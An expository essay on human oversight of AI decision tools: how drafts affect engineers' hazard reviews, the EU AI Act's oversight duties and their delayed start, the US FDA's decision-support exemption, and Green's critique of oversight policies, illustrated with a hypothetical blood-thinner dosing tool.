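For a team that already has safety engineers, the time saved depends on how long they spend looking for what the drafts left out. Suppose an engineer needs 10 minutes to write an unsafe control action and 4 minutes to check one. At the rates in the wheel brake study, she could check 50 drafts in 200 minutes and keep 39, which would have taken her 390 minutes to write. She saves about three hours, minus any time she spends looking for omissions.

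Her search may also be worse for having read the draft. Siddique calls this effect the competence shadow, and it can occur even when everything in the draft is correct. It is thus broader than automation bias. His model can be written as

$$Q = a + (1-a)\,r\,h,$$

where $Q$ is the share of hazards in the final analysis, $a$ the share in the draft, and $h$ the share the engineer would find alone. The factor $r$ is the fraction of her own ability that she keeps when she looks for hazards the draft missed.

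Siddique sets $a$ at 0.65 and $h$ at 0.85. If the draft did not affect her search at all, $r$ would be 1 and the final analysis would contain about 95% of the hazards. But he assumes that the draft narrows what she thinks of, that checking it takes 70% of her effort, that she drops 30% of her own findings because the draft lacks them, and that managers cut the time available by 40%. Together these give

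$$r = 0.8 \times 0.3 \times 0.7 \times 0.6 \approx 0.10,$$

and the final analysis contains only 68% of the hazards, fewer than she would have found alone.

Siddique says that these values are illustrative and that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The break-even point is more useful. With the same $a$ and $h$, reviewing a draft beats working alone only if $r$ is above about 0.67, so the engineer must keep about two-thirds of her ability to find what is missing. Siddique calls for experiments that could test this by giving some engineers a draft and others a blank page.

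He also considers having the engineer complete her own analysis before the model looks for gaps, which raises the estimate to 90%, though that number is also illustrative. This order lets the model add hazards to her list without influencing how she wrote it. Most of its mistakes will be false additions, which she is well placed to reject. However, she loses most of the time a draft would have saved.

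An engineer who traces for herself how a brake command could arrive late also learns which sensors and delays matter, and she can use that knowledge when a supplier changes the radar or investigators ask why a car failed to stop. She may learn less from reading a correct entry in a draft, and that risk is probably greatest for trainees, as it is in medicine. The studies described here do not measure this loss, partly because it would appear only on later projects.

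## Laws that require a person able to interpret the output

For some uses of machine learning, the law sets conditions for the person who reads the output. European law requires organisations to put capable people in charge of high-risk systems. American law exempts some medical software from regulation if a health professional can independently check the basis of its recommendations. An engineering company, by contrast, can decide for itself how closely its engineers must read a drafted hazard analysis.

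A hypothetical hospital tool recommends a dose of a blood thinner based on a patient's age, weight, kidney tests and other medicines. Too much can cause dangerous bleeding, and too little can let a clot form. For one patient, the tool uses a kidney test from three weeks ago, before he fell ill, and recommends twice the dose he can safely take.

### Articles 13, 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its main safety requirements apply to high-risk systems. These include AI in medical devices that an outside body must assess before sale, and the dosing tool is assumed to fall into this category. The three most relevant articles are *Article 13*, *Article 14* and *Article 26*, and the European Commission publishes their current text.

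Article 13 requires the provider, the company that makes the tool, to make it transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the tool's purpose, its tested accuracy and any known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, such as basing a recommended dose on an old kidney test. The company must also supply information that helps users interpret the output, but only "where applicable". Article 13 does not require a glass-box model or any particular kind of explanation.

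Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- intervene, or stop the system safely

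These duties concern what the provider makes possible. A warning on the screen may enable a doctor to remain aware of automation bias, but she may still accept the double dose. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy. The doctor is there partly to catch what the provider's own checks missed.

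Article 14 of the Act sets no minimum number of people to confirm a drug dose, but it is stricter about systems that identify people remotely, for instance by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It does not say that they must be domain experts, but someone without clinical training is unlikely to be competent to judge a dose. The hospital must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think that using the tool as instructed may endanger patients, it must inform the company and the authorities and stop using it. A doctor who spots the old kidney test can correct one patient's dose, but the hospital then has to consider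 whether other patients are at risk.

### When the European duties begin

None of these duties applies to the dosing tool yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 and left the wording of Articles 13, 14 and 26 unchanged. Those articles will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by use, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

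If the hospital's tool is on the market before August 2028, the duties will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

The Omnibus also softened a separate duty on training. Organisations must now support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The hospital would still have to appoint a competent overseer under Article 26.

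Further changes are possible before 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where existing product law already protects people as well as the AI Act does. It can limit the Act's duties there, including those in Articles 13 and 14 but not those in Article 26.

Under the Omnibus, Articles 13, 14 and 26 no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add requirements to machinery law that reflect Articles 13 and 14, among others, but not Article 26. The Omnibus did not make the same change for medical devices, an omission that Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) describes as regrettable.

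The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), which is not yet law, would revise the rules on medical devices and change their place in the AI Act. According to Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* (2026), device law would become the main framework for medical AI. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the European Parliament's public health committee has since backed removing duplicate requirements, but also wants hospitals to have rules on human oversight of high-risk devices.

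### The American exemption for decision support

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the dosing tool if it counts as a medical device. Congress excluded some decision support software from that definition in December 2016 through the 21st Century Cures Act, according to the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

Software must meet four conditions to qualify. It may not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's records, and it must support a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. The fourth condition, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) describes it, is that the software must be intended to let the professional independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation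 when deciding about a patient.

In its 2022 guidance, the FDA held that software for time-critical decisions failed the third condition, on supporting a professional. A January 2026 revision moved this point to the fourth condition, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The FDA now considers the urgency of the decision and the software's level of automation when judging whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation. This placement makes more sense, because a doctor with two minutes to act still receives support but may not have time to check it.

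Covington sees no real change in the FDA's approach to urgent decisions and notes that the agency still has not defined "time-critical". An article in the National Law Review adds that at least one passage still places urgency under the third condition. The FDA issued the revision on 6 January and replaced it with another version on 29 January.

The revision also helps the dosing tool, which gives a single recommendation. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* reports that the FDA now more explicitly permits software to do this.

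The exemption still excludes software that analyses images, such as skin-lesion classifiers and mammography programs. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) gives the example of software that summarises a radiologist's written findings and recommends a diagnosis for her to review. The FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against this software, but a program that analyses the scan itself would still be a device.

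According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends meeting the fourth condition by stating, in the software or its labelling, the intended use, the patients it is for, the inputs it needs and, in plain language, how its developers built and validated the algorithm. The software should also show relevant information about the patient, including what is unknown, according to another article in the National Law Review. The dosing tool could do this by displaying the kidney result with its date.

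### One tool under both laws

A doctor setting tomorrow's dose on a hospital ward has time to look at the kidney result, so the tool could well qualify for the exemption if it displays the information the FDA recommends. In an emergency department, a doctor may need the dose within minutes for a patient with a clot in the lung. The FDA might then consider the decision time-critical and treat the same tool as a device. In Europe the tool would be high-risk in both settings, although the oversight measures would have to suit each one.

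| | EU rules for a high-risk device | US exemption, if the tool qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment before sale | By an outside body | None by the FDA |
| Information for the doctor | Purpose, tested accuracy, known limits, help with interpretation where applicable | Basis of the recommendation, patient's data, plain-language account of the algorithm |
| Over-reliance | Doctor must be able to remain aware of it | Doctor must be able to avoid relying primarily on the tool |
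| Hospital's duties | Appoint competent overseers, monitor the tool, suspend it if it seems dangerous | None under the exemption |
| Proof that doctors catch wrong doses | No explicit requirement | No explicit requirement |

European law adds the doctor's review to other safeguards, whereas the American exemption drops FDA review on the grounds that the doctor can review the tool herself. An error she misses is therefore more likely to reach the patient under the exemption, unless the company or hospital has its own checks.

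Neither law explicitly requires proof that overseers catch errors. The accuracy figures under Article 13 describe the system alone, without a doctor. An assessor could argue that a system people can "effectively" oversee should come with evidence from users, but Article 14 does not specify what share of errors overseers must catch. The American condition depends on what the company intends the software to enable. Displaying the date of the kidney test helps meet that condition whether or not doctors notice it.

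### Green's case against relying on oversight

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 policy documents, including the original proposal for the AI Act, and found that they rarely cited evidence that oversight works. Some restricted only decisions that a machine makes alone, so an agency can avoid the restriction by having an employee approve every output without thinking. Others left the final decision to a person or called for "meaningful" oversight, in which the person can override the algorithm, understands it and weighs other information.

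Green argues that people cannot reliably do what these policies require. Those who are free to override an algorithm often do so in the wrong cases, and explanations can make them trust a wrong answer more. He also sees a contradiction in adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than an agency's staff, then asking the same staff to find the algorithm's mistakes.

Green's second argument is that oversight rules can do harm by making a faulty system seem acceptable. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief blamed a poor investigation and the technology companies blamed the people who used the system. The chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such a system.

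Green finds a similar problem in a 2016 ruling by the Wisconsin Supreme Court. The court let judges consider a score that predicted reoffending, provided they used their own discretion. It then upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed it without the score. But a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences.

The American exemption comes close to the same contradiction. If the doctor would have chosen the same dose anyway, the tool has added little, and if it changes her mind, she has relied on it to some extent. The word "primarily" allows some reliance. For example, the tool might draw her attention to a weak kidney, and she could then work out the dose herself.

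Green's claim about people's abilities is too broad. He acknowledges that call workers in Allegheny County overrode many wrong scores, and later experiments found that people and AI together can outperform either alone when the people are better at the task than the AI. But his case against the policies does not depend on oversight always failing. If oversight works for some tools and not others, a law that assumes it works will leave some patients unprotected while reassuring them that they are safe.

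### The case for imperfect oversight

A defender of these laws can reply that even if oversight doesn't catch every error, it gives someone the authority to intervene and establishes who must answer for the decision.

Suppose doctors notice only one wrong dose in ten. That is poor protection for any one patient. But if a fault makes the tool recommend a wrong dose for everyone, and doctors' chances of noticing are independent, the probability that at least one of them has noticed after 20 patients is

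$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88.$$

The hospital could then stop the tool before it harmed hundreds more. This works only if the doctor reports what she saw. In Allegheny County, workers often overrode wrong scores, but there is no evidence that any of them recognised the software fault. An error that affects one patient in a thousand would also take a long time to catch this way.

The argument about responsibility is strongest where the law holds the right people responsible. Article 26 places its duties on the hospital, not the doctor, and requires the hospital to give the doctor authority and support. This partly answers Green's worry that frontline staff will take the blame. But a company could write in its instructions that doctors must check the date of every kidney test, then cite that instruction to blame the doctor after a patient dies. Green would also say that even a good overseer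 cannot justify a system that violates people's rights.

In 2016, Holzinger argued for including doctors in the learning process. In 2025, he and his colleagues asked whether human oversight of AI systems is still possible. For the dosing tool, the answer depends on the error. A doctor can see that a kidney test is three weeks old, but she has no direct way to check a pattern a network learned from the records of 100,000 patients.

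### Evidence before adoption

Green proposes that a government agency justify an algorithm in writing before using it, rather than simply removing the human overseer. The agency would first have to show that the use is acceptable, that the algorithm is trustworthy and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgement. It would then need experiments showing that people can oversee the algorithm and make better decisions with it. Green suggests starting with laypeople, because such studies are quick and low-stakes, and then testing the professionals who would use the algorithm. The agency would publish its case, and could use the algorithm only after a public review had approved it.

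The public review suits a government agency better than a private hospital, but either could use the experiments. Laypeople would be of little use in testing the dosing tool because they cannot judge a dose. A hospital could instead ask some doctors to set doses with the tool and others without it, and include recommendations based on outdated kidney tests. This would show how often doctors correct wrong doses and how often they replace right ones with wrong ones. Those two rates determine whether the doctors' review reduces errors.

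Such a study need not be large. If doctors correct about 60% of wrong recommendations, the hospital could measure that rate to within 10 percentage points, with 95% confidence, from roughly 90 independent responses to wrong recommendations. It would need somewhat more responses if each doctor judged several cases, and many more to detect a small overall benefit. The company could print the correction rate in the instructions that Article 13 requires, next to the accuracy of the tool alone.
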